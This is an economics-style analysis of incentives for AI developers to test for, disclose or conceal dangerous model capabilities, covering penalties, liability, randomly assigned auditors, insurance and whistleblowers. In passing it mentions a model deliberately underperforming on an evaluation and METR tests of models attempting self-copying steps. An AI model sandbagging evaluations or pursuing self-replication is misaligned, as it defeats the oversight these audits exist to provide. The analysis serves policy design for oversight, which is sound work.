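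Suppose a product's harm is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and buyers know that half of all firms have tested their products. In equilibrium, firms that have found a harm above about 59 stay silent, and buyers treat every silent firm's product as if its harm were 59. If 90 percent of firms have tested, the cut-off rises to 76, and if 99 percent have, it rises to 91. Firms disclose every harm they find only when buyers are certain that every firm has tested.

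A developer with an alarming result can likewise stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. A public list of the tests each developer has run would prevent this, even if the results stayed private. But a developer that expected the list to expose an alarming result could avoid the test.

### Will the developer run the test?

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied free tests in 1985. If a firm can suppress the result, it loses nothing by running a free test, since it can publish only good news. Buyers know this, so they stop believing that a silent firm is merely ignorant, and unravelling works again. A duty to publish every result can undo this, because if firms obey it, only those that have not tested stay silent, and buyers have no reason to think worse of them. A firm that fears bad news more than it hopes for good news can then safely leave its product untested.

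In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing costs money, and some firms can do it more cheaply than others. Mandatory disclosure lets consumers learn more of what firms know, but it also makes a test less valuable to a firm, because the firm can no longer suppress a bad result. Fewer firms therefore test, and firms know less overall. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

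The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI capabilities than for ordinary products. A voluntary rule leads more firms to test, so consumers hear about more of the safe products. With dangerous capabilities, the public mainly needs to hear about findings of danger, which firms would suppress under a voluntary rule. The case would be stronger if developers that discovered a danger added safeguards without disclosing it, but then they would already bear most of the burden of reporting.

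Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. He finds that sellers who may keep quiet have too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring them to disclose it is socially desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that this result depends on buyers and sellers knowing equally little at the start. If owners already know more about their assets before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome. AI developers are in that position, because they know how the previous model scored and how much computing power went into the new one, and so often have a good idea of what a test would find.

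Suppose a developer in the running example thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its new model is over the threshold. A test that would certainly reveal a crossing costs 2 (in millions of dollars, as before). If the developer tests and reports honestly, it pays 2 for the test and another 100 with probability 0.3, or 32 on average. If it does not test, it pays only when the model is over the threshold and an audit shows this, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If it then loses 500, not testing costs 30 on average.

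The developer therefore skips the test. A loss of 500 is just enough to make a developer report a crossing it knows about, but not enough to make it pay for the test as well.

A regulator would probably punish an untested developer less, since it never lied. If the developer loses only 200, made up of 100 for the safeguards and a penalty of 100, not testing costs just 12. Testing pays only when the loss reaches 32 / 0.06, or about 533. In general, if T is the cost of the test and g is the developer's own estimate of the chance of a crossing, the loss for an untested developer must be at least

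(K + T/g) / (pq).

| Developer's estimate of a crossing (g) | Cost of testing and reporting | Cost of not testing, if the loss is 200 | Cost of not testing, if the loss is 500 | Smallest loss that makes testing pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 700 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 12 | 30 | 533 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 32 | 80 | 513 |

When the loss is 200, the saving from not testing grows from 5 to 50 as the developer's estimate of the chance of a crossing rises. Lenient treatment of ignorance therefore gives the developers most likely to find a crossing the strongest reason not to test. When the loss is above 500, those same developers are the first to test. A developer that thinks a crossing very unlikely still won't test unless the loss is very large. If it puts the chance at 1 percent, the loss would have to be 1,500.

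Tests can also be useful to the developer. If a test is worth 2 or more for other reasons, the developer in the example will run it when the loss is 500. Tests of hacking ability overlap with the programming skills that customers pay for, so developers probably have commercial reasons to run them. They have less reason to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### Fines that depend on whether the firm looked

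Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, study the same reluctance among polluters. One of their cases is the Coors Brewing Company, which discovered during a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state would never have known of the violations if the company had not disclosed them, but it used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

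In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm must pay to investigate before it can know what harm it is causing or correct it. It then decides whether to fix what it finds. The regulator may discover a harm that the firm has not fixed, and is more likely to do so if the firm has investigated, because investigations leave documents and witnesses. The regulator wants the firm to fix any harm that costs less to fix than to leave alone, and to investigate whenever the expected savings from such fixes exceed the cost of investigating.

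The usual remedies cannot get firms both to investigate and to fix what they find. Suppose a harm of 60 would cost 40 to fix, and the regulator discovers it 20 percent of the time if the firm has investigated and 10 percent if it has not. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless, a fine of 300 gives the right incentive to a firm that has investigated. It would pay 60 on average if it left the harm alone, so it spends 40 on the repair. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only 30. It will choose not to investigate, even if investigating is free, because it would then spend 40 on the repair.

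Strict liability also discourages investigation when the harm is not worth fixing. If the repair would cost 90, a firm that investigates will leave the harm alone, so investigating doubles its expected fine from 30 to 60 without reducing the harm. A negligence rule, which fines a firm only for harms that it should have fixed, removes this deterrent. But a firm that has not investigated still expects to pay only 30 for a harm that it could fix for 40.

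Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making the fine depend on whether the firm investigated. In the example, a firm that investigated would pay 300 and a firm that did not would pay 600, so each would expect to pay 60. Investigating and fixing the harm then costs the firm 40 plus the cost of the investigation, so the firm investigates whenever the investigation costs less than 20, which is also when society gains from it. A firm that investigated would avoid the higher fine even if it neither fixed nor disclosed what it found.

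The same reasoning applies to the running example if test files help auditors. Suppose the chance of getting caught is 0.2 for a developer that has tested its model and 0.1 for one that has not. A total loss of 500 is enough to make the tested developer report. The untested developer must face a loss of 1,000 to have the same expected loss per crossing, and about 1,067 to also cover the cost of the test.

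The problem arises only if a developer's own investigation makes detection more likely. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that in an earlier model by Shavell, where investigating has no effect on detection, ordinary strict liability works well. For AI developers, investigating probably raises the chance of detection a lot when auditors read the developer's files, and only a little when they test the model directly.

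A regulator usually cannot see how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes. One is the way in which the violation came to light. In their example, the regulator catches 30 percent of violators that investigated, 70 percent of them through revealing documents. It catches 15 percent of those that did not investigate, only 20 percent of them through documents. It therefore charges a low fine when documents reveal the violation and eight times the harm when they do not. The paper gives the low fine as a third of the harm, but the sums work only if it is four thirds:

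0.21 × 4/3 + 0.09 × 8 = 1 and 0.03 × 4/3 + 0.12 × 8 = 1.

The expected fine then equals the harm whether or not the firm investigated. For an AI developer, this would mean a smaller penalty when the auditor found the crossing in the developer's own test files. This makes sense in the model because the files make detection more likely, but it would be hard to defend in public because they also show that the developer knew. Environmental criminal law instead punishes firms more severely if they knew about a violation.

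Disclosure can also show that a firm has investigated, since a firm cannot give a verifiable account of a harm it never looked for. A lower fine for disclosed violations therefore rewards firms for investigating. But firms may disclose small violations to distract the regulator from large ones, as Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge. For example, an AI developer could publish a careful report on its model's hacking abilities without testing whether the model can help make biological weapons. The regulator also still has to audit firms, because those that find investigation too expensive will have nothing to disclose.

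The remaining proposal, called inverse negligence, adds a fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. The regulator has to know what the firm would have done, which is difficult for most pollution. It may be easier for AI, because a developer that has promised safeguards above a capability threshold can hardly claim that it would have done nothing if it had known its model had crossed the threshold.

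All these schemes require the regulator to know how much investigation raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest asking firms, which have little reason to lie when each answer is one of many. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each would know that its answer could affect its own fines.

### Liability and the paper trail

Lawsuits can discourage testing in the same way as fines. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing. In its example, an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design flaw, and the email later implicates the company in court. Casper and his colleagues argue that companies tend to suppress evidence of danger when they have no duty to keep records. The advice is for companies in general, and it does not show how many AI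 developers follow it.

Ramakrishnan applies this argument to frontier AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that tests thoroughly can use its records to show that it took reasonable care. But the same records may help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of cars and chemicals face similar lawsuits, but regulators also push them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because developers don't face that pressure, and society relies heavily on them to discover the risks.

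Strict liability may not remove a developer's reason to avoid finding out. A victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, so the developer's knowledge would matter less, but Ramakrishnan argues that knowledge would still affect punitive damages and that evidence linking the model to the harm would become even riskier to hold. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights has no record of who uses the model, so the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show that the attacker used it. Under a negligence rule, the developer has a reason to hesitate that it lacks under strict liability, because a court might find that publishing the weights was careless.

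In Polinsky and Shavell's model, by contrast, strict liability makes the choice of disclosure rule irrelevant. Firms always compensate consumers for harm, so consumers do not need to know the risk, and prices reflect it. The disagreement depends on whether victims can trace the harm to the firm and whether the firm can pay, both of which are doubtful for the worst uses of AI.

One remedy is to keep the records out of court. By 2000, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, 21 US states had passed laws that protected the results of companies' environmental self-audits from use as evidence. A similar privilege for capability tests would make testing less legally risky for developers, but it could also keep the results from the people who most needed them.

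Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that cause harm and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it, or did not employ independent investigators. This resembles Pfaff and Sanchirico's higher fine for firms that did not look. Ramakrishnan doubts extra damages would be enough, because the worst harms could cost more than a developer owns. In the running example, a developer that can lose at most 300 will not test to avoid a loss of 533. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and allow independent parties to check that they do.

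Casper and colleagues also favour a legal duty. Their fifteen proposals include internal and outside risk assessments and a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. Once the law requires records and outsiders can examine them, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down, and thin or missing records count against it. Casper and colleagues expect this to push developers towards better safety practices. They also argue that poor knowledge of AI risks is a reason to adopt such rules early, since record-keeping rules cost much less than limits on what developers may build.

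A duty of this kind can work with a small penalty. Suppose a regulator requires a record of a proper test, and an auditor always notices if the record is missing. A developer that would lose 200 if an audit revealed an untested crossing spends 12 on average by not testing, compared with 32 by testing. If the audit probability is 0.5, a fine of 40 for the missing record adds 20 to the average cost of not testing, which closes the gap. Without the duty, the regulator would have to raise the loss for an untested crossing by about 333. The small fine is enough because it applies whenever an audit finds no record, even if the model is harmless.

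A regulator could also assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do, and treat every model as over the threshold until a proper test shows otherwise. Not testing would then cost the developer the full 100 for safeguards, compared with 32 for testing and reporting honestly. A developer that was almost certain its model was over the threshold might skip the test and accept the safeguards, which would do no harm.

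### Tests that find too little

Both rules encourage developers to run the cheapest test that the regulator will accept. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of narrow required tests. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. They also require mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not to check whether the smoke is poisonous.

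The equivalent for AI is weak elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions, more tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. Suppose a model succeeds at a network attack in 10 percent of attempts. A developer that lets it try five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing no success. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about half a percent. In either case, a developer that saw no success could truthfully report that it had run the test and the model had failed, but five failed attempts would be much weaker evidence that the model can't carry out the attack.

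Suppose a weak test costs 1 and detects a crossing only a quarter of the time. If an audit later finds a crossing that the test missed, the regulator treats the miss as an honest mistake, and the developer pays only the 100 for safeguards. With a 0.3 chance of a crossing, the developer pays 1 for the test and, on average, 7.5 for safeguards when it finds and reports a crossing and 4.5 when an audit finds one later. The total is 13, compared with 32 for a proper test. The proper test is the better choice only if a developer that tested weakly would lose at least 522 when an audit exposed a crossing, almost as much as the 533 needed if it had not tested at all.

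In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm either investigates and learns everything or does not investigate, so the model does not cover weak tests. But their principle extends to weak tests: the penalty for failing to detect that a model has crossed a capability threshold should fall as the effort behind the test rises. A regulator could require developers to record how many attempts they allowed the model, which tools it had and how long the testers worked. The regulator would then have some basis for treating a careful developer that missed something differently from one that barely looked.

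Auditors could also repeat the developer's test with more effort. If a model fails the developer's version but passes the auditor's, using tools that were available to both, the gap suggests weak elicitation but does not prove bad faith. Elicitation methods improve quickly, so an auditor testing six months later may succeed with a technique that nobody knew at the time. The model may also have underperformed on purpose in one test and not in the other. A fair rule would therefore compare the developer's effort with what a competent tester could have done at the time of the original test.

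## Who should do the auditing, and who should pay?

The running example assumes that an audit finds a hidden capability 40 percent of the time, whoever carries it out, but real auditors differ. An auditor needs the skill to draw out a model's abilities, enough access to try, and a reason to report what it finds. If an auditor would find a hidden capability half the time and report 80 percent of its finds, detection power, q, is 0.4. If it reports only 35 percent of them, because the developer pays it and may not hire it again, q falls to 0.175, and the smallest total loss that keeps developers honest rises from $500 million to about $1,143 million. A study of pollution auditors in India implies a reporting rate of roughly 35 percent.

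### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. Under the rules, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the licence of an auditor who files false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, and some auditors seem to have skipped some of the readings.

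Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, they assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

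The colleges also checked some of the plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit on airborne particles, but 59 percent of the back-checks exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent.

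The results also give a rough estimate of the share of actual violations that auditors report. Under the old rules, 44.3 percent of back-checks were over the limit, but only about 15.5 percent of audit readings were, so auditors reported about 35 percent of violations. Under the new rules, 38.5 percent of back-checks and 33.1 percent of audit readings were over the limit, so auditors reported about 86 percent. An AI auditor that finds half of all hidden capabilities and reports 86 percent of those it finds would have a q of 0.43, and a total loss of about 465 would be enough to keep developers honest.

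Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it worked under the new rules. The change therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases. Below one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10 percent. Better auditing therefore changed behaviour mainly where the penalty was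 already severe, as the truthful-reporting condition would predict, because it multiplies q by S.

The experiment cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A few very dirty plants account for part of the fall in emissions, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might collude with the auditors over time. The results persuaded Gujarat to reform its system in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment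 and double-checking of auditors' work.

Random assignment could work for AI audits, though an auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Back-checks are harder to adapt to AI. A second engineer can remeasure a chimney with the same instruments and know whether the first reading was plausible, but when a second team of AI auditors also finds nothing, both teams may have missed the same thing.

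Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could have a model trained to conceal a harmless ability and give it to auditors along with ordinary models. An auditor that found 8 of 20 planted abilities would have an estimated q of 0.4. With so few trials, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, and a planted ability may be easier to find than a real one. But such tests would measure skill as well as honesty, and they would not require anyone to know already what a real model can do.

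### What auditors can see

Even an honest and skilled auditor is limited by how much access they have. The published evidence on access to frontier models is thin and goes out of date quickly. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) draws on a UK government review that separates three kinds of audit. Governance audits check whether a company follows its procedures. Empirical audits measure what a released system does to its users and to society. Technical audits look for ways a system can fail. Only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence of what a system can do, but regulation mostly relies on governance audits. Companies often carried out technical audits themselves, because these were expensive and needed people who had worked with very large models.

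Exceptions include the tests that METR, a non-profit research organisation, ran on early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The models could not carry out a full plan to copy themselves, but they managed many of the steps. Tests like these show that outsiders can learn something useful before a release. But the developers had agreed to them, so the results don't show how often outsiders would find an ability that a developer wanted to hide.

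Suppose an auditor who can only send questions to the finished model has a q of 0.2, one who can also test a version without safeguards has 0.4, and one who can also read internal test records and retrain the model has 0.6. With S at 500, the regulator would have to audit every report if it used the first auditor, half of them with the second, and one in three with the last. These values are guesses, but they show why a developer that chooses its auditor can weaken the audit in two ways: by picking a lenient firm or by giving a strict one little access. Assigning auditors at random while leaving access to negotiation would prevent the developer from picking a lenient firm, but not from limiting access.

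### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

A central pool also needs a rule for paying auditors. Bova et al. argue that rewarding them for each violation they catch can leave nobody doing serious audits.

In the model, each auditor first chooses its quality. A high-quality auditor spends more on tools and staff and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. A low-quality auditor never catches one. Without government support, the high-quality auditor loses 1 (in arbitrary units) for each company it audits, and the low-quality auditor breaks even. The government cannot tell them apart in advance. AI companies race to be first with a new capability and can go faster by skipping safety work, at some risk of a disaster. They see the auditor's quality before deciding whether to skip safety work. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it down, in the main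 example to half the speed of a safe one.

The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Bova et al. call this an "adversarial incentive", and the earlier draft, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), used the word "bounty". Or the government can pay every auditor a fee and take the fee back if it learns that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Bova et al. call this a "vigilant incentive". With either payment set at 1.2, auditors earn the following.

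| Payment | How companies behave | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 |
| Bounty | Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 |
| Fee | Always unsafe | −0.57 | 0 |
| Fee | Safe only under a high-quality auditor | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fee | Always safe | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, an auditor that invests in quality deters companies from cutting corners, so it has no violations to catch and earns −1. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty does not help, because the auditor would still lose 1 once companies noticed its quality and behaved safely. With a bounty of 2, it would earn 0.2, but only while companies were still unsafe. When Bova et al. simulated auditors and companies that copy their more successful rivals, no auditor invested in quality under bounties, and companies behaved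 as though there were no audits.

This is a more severe version of the problem in the inspection game, where honest developers leave the inspector with no reason to look. Some auditing continued in that game because the developer did not know whether an audit was coming. If developers could not observe an auditor's quality, a bounty would likewise sustain some good auditing. With a bounty of 10 and a detection rate of 0.6, bounties would cover the extra cost of 1 for a good audit only while at least one developer in six was hiding something.

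The fee works because auditors earn it when nothing goes wrong. If companies are safe only under a high-quality auditor, only good auditors keep the fee, so investing in quality is profitable whenever the fee exceeds the extra cost of a good audit. The fee fails when companies are reckless whoever audits them, because even good auditors miss some of them, lose the fee and give up. It also fails when companies become safe out of habit, because bad auditors then earn more than good ones, standards slip, and companies may start hiding again. Even so, many simulated auditors invested in quality in the cases that matter most, where companies would otherwise skip precautions that society wants them to take.

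A government can take back a fee only if it finds out what the auditor missed, and Bova et al. stress that it must monitor AI companies itself. This is difficult with hidden capabilities, which may never come to light. Suppose the government learns of a missed capability with probability m. A careless auditor then keeps its fee with probability 1 − m, so an auditor does better financially with a good audit only if the fee is at least the extra cost of that audit divided by m. If a good audit costs 4 and a careless one costs 1, the extra cost is 3, and a government that learns of one miss in ten would have to pay at least 30 per audit. Planted abilities would help, since the government would always know when an auditor had missed one.

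The model has other limits. Its main version has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 changes nothing, but cutting the number of companies to 10 makes the fee less effective, and fewer than 10 companies build frontier models. The model also assumes that the players learn by imitation, although Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may plan further ahead. It leaves out collusion, in which a company quietly rewards its auditor for a good report. Nobody knows what detection rate real auditors would achieve.

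Mixing the two payments is risky. In the simulations, good auditing collapsed when bounties made up a fifth of the money but survived when they made up a tenth. Bova et al. warn that other schemes can act as bounties, such as ranking auditors by how many violations they expose. Bounties may also tempt auditors to exaggerate, which would cause more of the false alarms that honest developers fear. The software industry's bug bounties differ because the company itself pays outsiders to find flaws and seldom suffers for what they find.

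A penalty for negligent auditors can also drive bad auditors out of the market. But if good auditors still miss 40 percent of unsafe companies, as they do in the model, they would sometimes have to pay the penalty too, and a large one might make them leave as well.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Some scholars would leave most of the auditing to a private market. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes proposals in which the state sets safety goals and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets", Dean Ball calls his "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's into model legislation. They argue that governments understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers would be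 closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve. A bill in Congress and a pilot scheme in Connecticut already take this approach.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would grade leniently to win repeat business, and developers could shop around for a lenient one. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. Some versions of the proposal, such as California's SB 813 as he describes it, also shield certified developers from lawsuits. A developer would then do only what earned the certificate, even if another precaution would reduce the risk more cheaply.

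Supporters reply that the state could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil answers that a state able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgements would hardly need them. Experience in Gujarat partly supports him, since the regulator there could withdraw auditors' licences and they misreported anyway. But the Gujarat reform kept private auditors and changed only who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. The regulator did not need its own experts for the back-checks, because engineering colleges did them, on only a fifth of the readings. Weil's objection is therefore strong against verifiers that developers hire, but much weaker against verifiers that a regulator assigns and pays from a levy.

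Weil himself proposes making developers carry liability insurance. An insurer has a financial reason to judge the risk correctly, because it would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose customers if it set it too high. It could hire the same specialists a verifier would, or contract the evaluation out to an independent firm. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge which models were safe. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company that supporters of private verification often praise, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned.

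He also argues that a short history of losses need not prevent insurance, since insurers covered satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much loss data, and they can charge more where they have little evidence. Policies can run for a year and cover the developer as a whole. A new frontier training run, a release of a model's weights or an unexpected capability would trigger a fresh assessment.

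Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, argue that insurance probably will not work without liability. If victims cannot successfully sue a developer, its insurer pays no claims and has little reason to check anything.

The more serious problem is that insurers care only about losses they would have to pay. Suppose a hidden capability has a 1 percent chance of causing 5,000 of harm, and the policy pays out at most 1,000. The expected harm is 50, the figure used earlier for the harm an audit prevents by finding a hidden capability, but the insurer expects to pay only 10. An audit costs 4 and finds a hidden capability 40 percent of the time, so auditing a developer that is certainly hiding one saves the insurer an expected 4, just enough to cover the audit. The insurer would therefore audit only if it thought every developer was hiding something, whereas an inspector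 that counted the whole harm would audit if it thought at least one in five was.

Weil accepts this point for extreme risks. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, and no private insurer could cover a loss that large. For such risks he would have insurers publish their assessments and face liability for false ones, and he would keep public oversight. He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that prevent catastrophes. That is plausible for theft and for accidents with AI agents, but less so for a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, which might not lead to any claims until a catastrophe occurred.

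An insurer's premium can also raise the cost of reporting honestly. If reporting a crossed threshold raised the premium by 20, the reporting burden, K, would rise from 100 to 120, and the total loss needed to keep the developer honest would rise from 500 to 600. Weil's surcharge for models that are hard to evaluate would offset part of this. If a developer that had proved nothing already paid 15 extra, reporting would add only 5 to its premium, and a total loss of 525 would be enough.

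Trout (2024) proposes a charge that avoids this side effect. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, in return for cover against disasters that private insurers cannot handle. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer would then pay the same whatever it reported about the model's abilities, and K would stay at 100. A similar levy could pay for randomly assigned auditors.

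Another idea is to make every frontier developer liable for part of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators are. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would give firms a reason to monitor one another, which would make it more likely that someone would notice a concealed result.

### Employees as a second source of detection

The people most likely to know about a hidden result work for the developer. Let w be the chance that an employee exposes it. If this is independent of the audit, the overall chance of detection is

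1 − (1 − pq) × (1 − w).

When pq is 0.2 and w is 0.1, the result is 0.28, as in the earlier example of a leak. The table also includes other values of w.

| Chance that staff expose hiding (w) | Overall chance of detection | Smallest total loss (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 417 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 357 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 278 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 227 |

To match the third row without help from employees, the regulator would have to audit 70 percent of reports instead of 50, or raise q from 0.4 to 0.56.

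A w of 0.1 is possible even if each person who knows about a result is unlikely to speak up. If 21 people know and each has a 0.5 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. A developer can reduce that chance to about 2.5 percent by telling only five people. This is another reason for rules that require developers to circulate test results widely inside the company.

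The weakest assumption here is that audits and employee reports are independent. A company that keeps its files from auditors may be equally good at keeping its staff quiet. In the extreme case, employees speak up only about results that an audit would have found anyway, and the overall chance of detection stays at 0.2.

A tip also has to help the auditor find proof. Suppose 10 percent of hidden results prompt a tip, and each tip leads to an audit. If the tip is only that something is wrong, the audit finds the capability 40 percent of the time, as usual, and the overall probability of detection rises only to 0.22. If the tip identifies which test the company buried and where the records are, the audit might succeed 90 percent of the time, and the overall probability would rise to 0.27. Employees therefore help most when they can describe the evidence to the regulator in detail, which confidentiality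 agreements may discourage.

Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, study what to offer employees who come forward. In their model, an employee can do something that benefits him but harms his employer and the public, such as ignoring time-consuming safety rules. The employer can write a contract that discourages this, or tolerate it. The authority audits some of the firms that have accidents, and it sometimes acquits the guilty but never convicts the innocent.

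Angelucci and Han find that an employee who confesses should face a smaller sanction than he would expect if he stayed silent, and none if he is risk-neutral. This makes misconduct more tempting, since the employee can confess and be treated leniently, but overall deterrence still rises without more audits. They compare this effect to that of leniency in cartel cases.

When an employee confesses, the employer should receive a partial reduction in its penalty. An employer that has tolerated the misconduct then has a reason to encourage the confession, which saves the authority an audit, but it still pays enough to regret having tolerated it. For a developer, the penalty after an employee's confession has the same limit as the penalty for its own late reports. With an audit probability of 0.65, the developer would rather keep the employee quiet if the penalty on top of the safeguards were more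 than 30.

These results fit some AI employees better than others. In Angelucci and Han's model, employees report their own misconduct, as a manager who signed a false capability report would, and leniency reduces their penalty. An engineer who merely saw the result has no penalty to reduce, and may lose a job or a career by speaking. Suppose coming forward would cost either of them 1 million dollars in lost earnings. If the manager faces a personal penalty of 2 million and a 20 percent chance of being caught, staying silent costs 0.4 million on average, so the manager would need a reward of at least 0.6 million on top of full leniency. The engineer would need the full million, or legal protection that reduced the lost earnings. To outbid the reward, a developer would have to pay everyone who knew.

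In an extension of Angelucci and Han's model, employers monitor their staff and can report them. The best policy then partly reduces the employer's sanction and punishes the reported employee in full. Angelucci and Han note that existing corporate leniency programmes often protect the employees as well. Full punishment works in their model because the employee, not the firm, gains from the misconduct. When an AI developer hides a capability, however, most of the gain goes to the company. Reducing the company's sanction for reporting an employee could let senior managers blame a junior evaluator for their own decision.

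## Does one developer's honesty depend on its rivals?

In the running example, an honest report costs the developer K = 100 whatever other companies do. But much of this reporting burden is lost sales, and a delayed developer loses more customers when its rivals launch on time. (Similarly, in the auditing model by Bova and colleagues, a company that skips safety work gains by getting ahead of one that does it.) A developer might therefore report a result if it expects its rival to be honest, and hide the same result otherwise.

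### Two developers and two equilibria

Suppose two developers have each found that a new model has crossed a threshold. Launching at the same time as the rival is worth 300 to a developer, launching ahead is worth 340, and launching behind is worth 180 (money is again in millions of dollars). A developer that reports the result launches late and pays 20 for safeguards. A developer that hides it launches on time but has an expected loss of 100, as in the running example. The table gives the average value of each choice to one developer.

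| | Rival reports | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | 280 | 160 |
| Developer hides | 240 | 200 |

K is how much more a developer earns from concealment that nobody discovers than from an honest report. If the rival reports, K is 340 − 280 = 60. If the rival hides, K is 300 − 160 = 140. Hiding costs 100 on average either way, which is more than 60 but less than 140, so each developer does best to copy the other. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both report and one in which both hide. Each developer would earn 80 more if both reported than if both hid, but a developer that starts reporting while its rival still hides drops from 200 to 160.

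With these numbers, a developer reports if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to report. Even a false rumour that the rival is cheating could therefore end honest reporting.

The regulator can remove this dependence by raising the chance of getting caught, pq. Below 0.12, developers hide whatever their rivals do. Between 0.12 and 0.28, both equilibria exist. At 0.28 or above, reporting is the best choice whatever the rival does, because the expected loss from getting caught is at least 0.28 × 500 = 140. With q at 0.4, the regulator would have to audit 70 percent of reports to reach 0.28.

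The regulator could also audit the two developers unequally. If it audits one at a rate of 0.7, that developer reports whatever its rival does. Knowing this, the other developer has a K of only 60, so an audit rate of 0.3 is enough to keep it honest. The regulator carries out one audit on average, as it would if it audited each developer half the time, but both developers hiding is no longer an equilibrium. However, the lightly audited developer stays honest only while it trusts the other to report.

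The example assumes that a developer loses more by falling behind (120) than it gains by getting ahead (40). If these numbers were swapped, K would be 140 when the rival reported and 60 when it hid, so one developer would report and the other would hide. The regulator would still need a pq of 0.28 to make both report.

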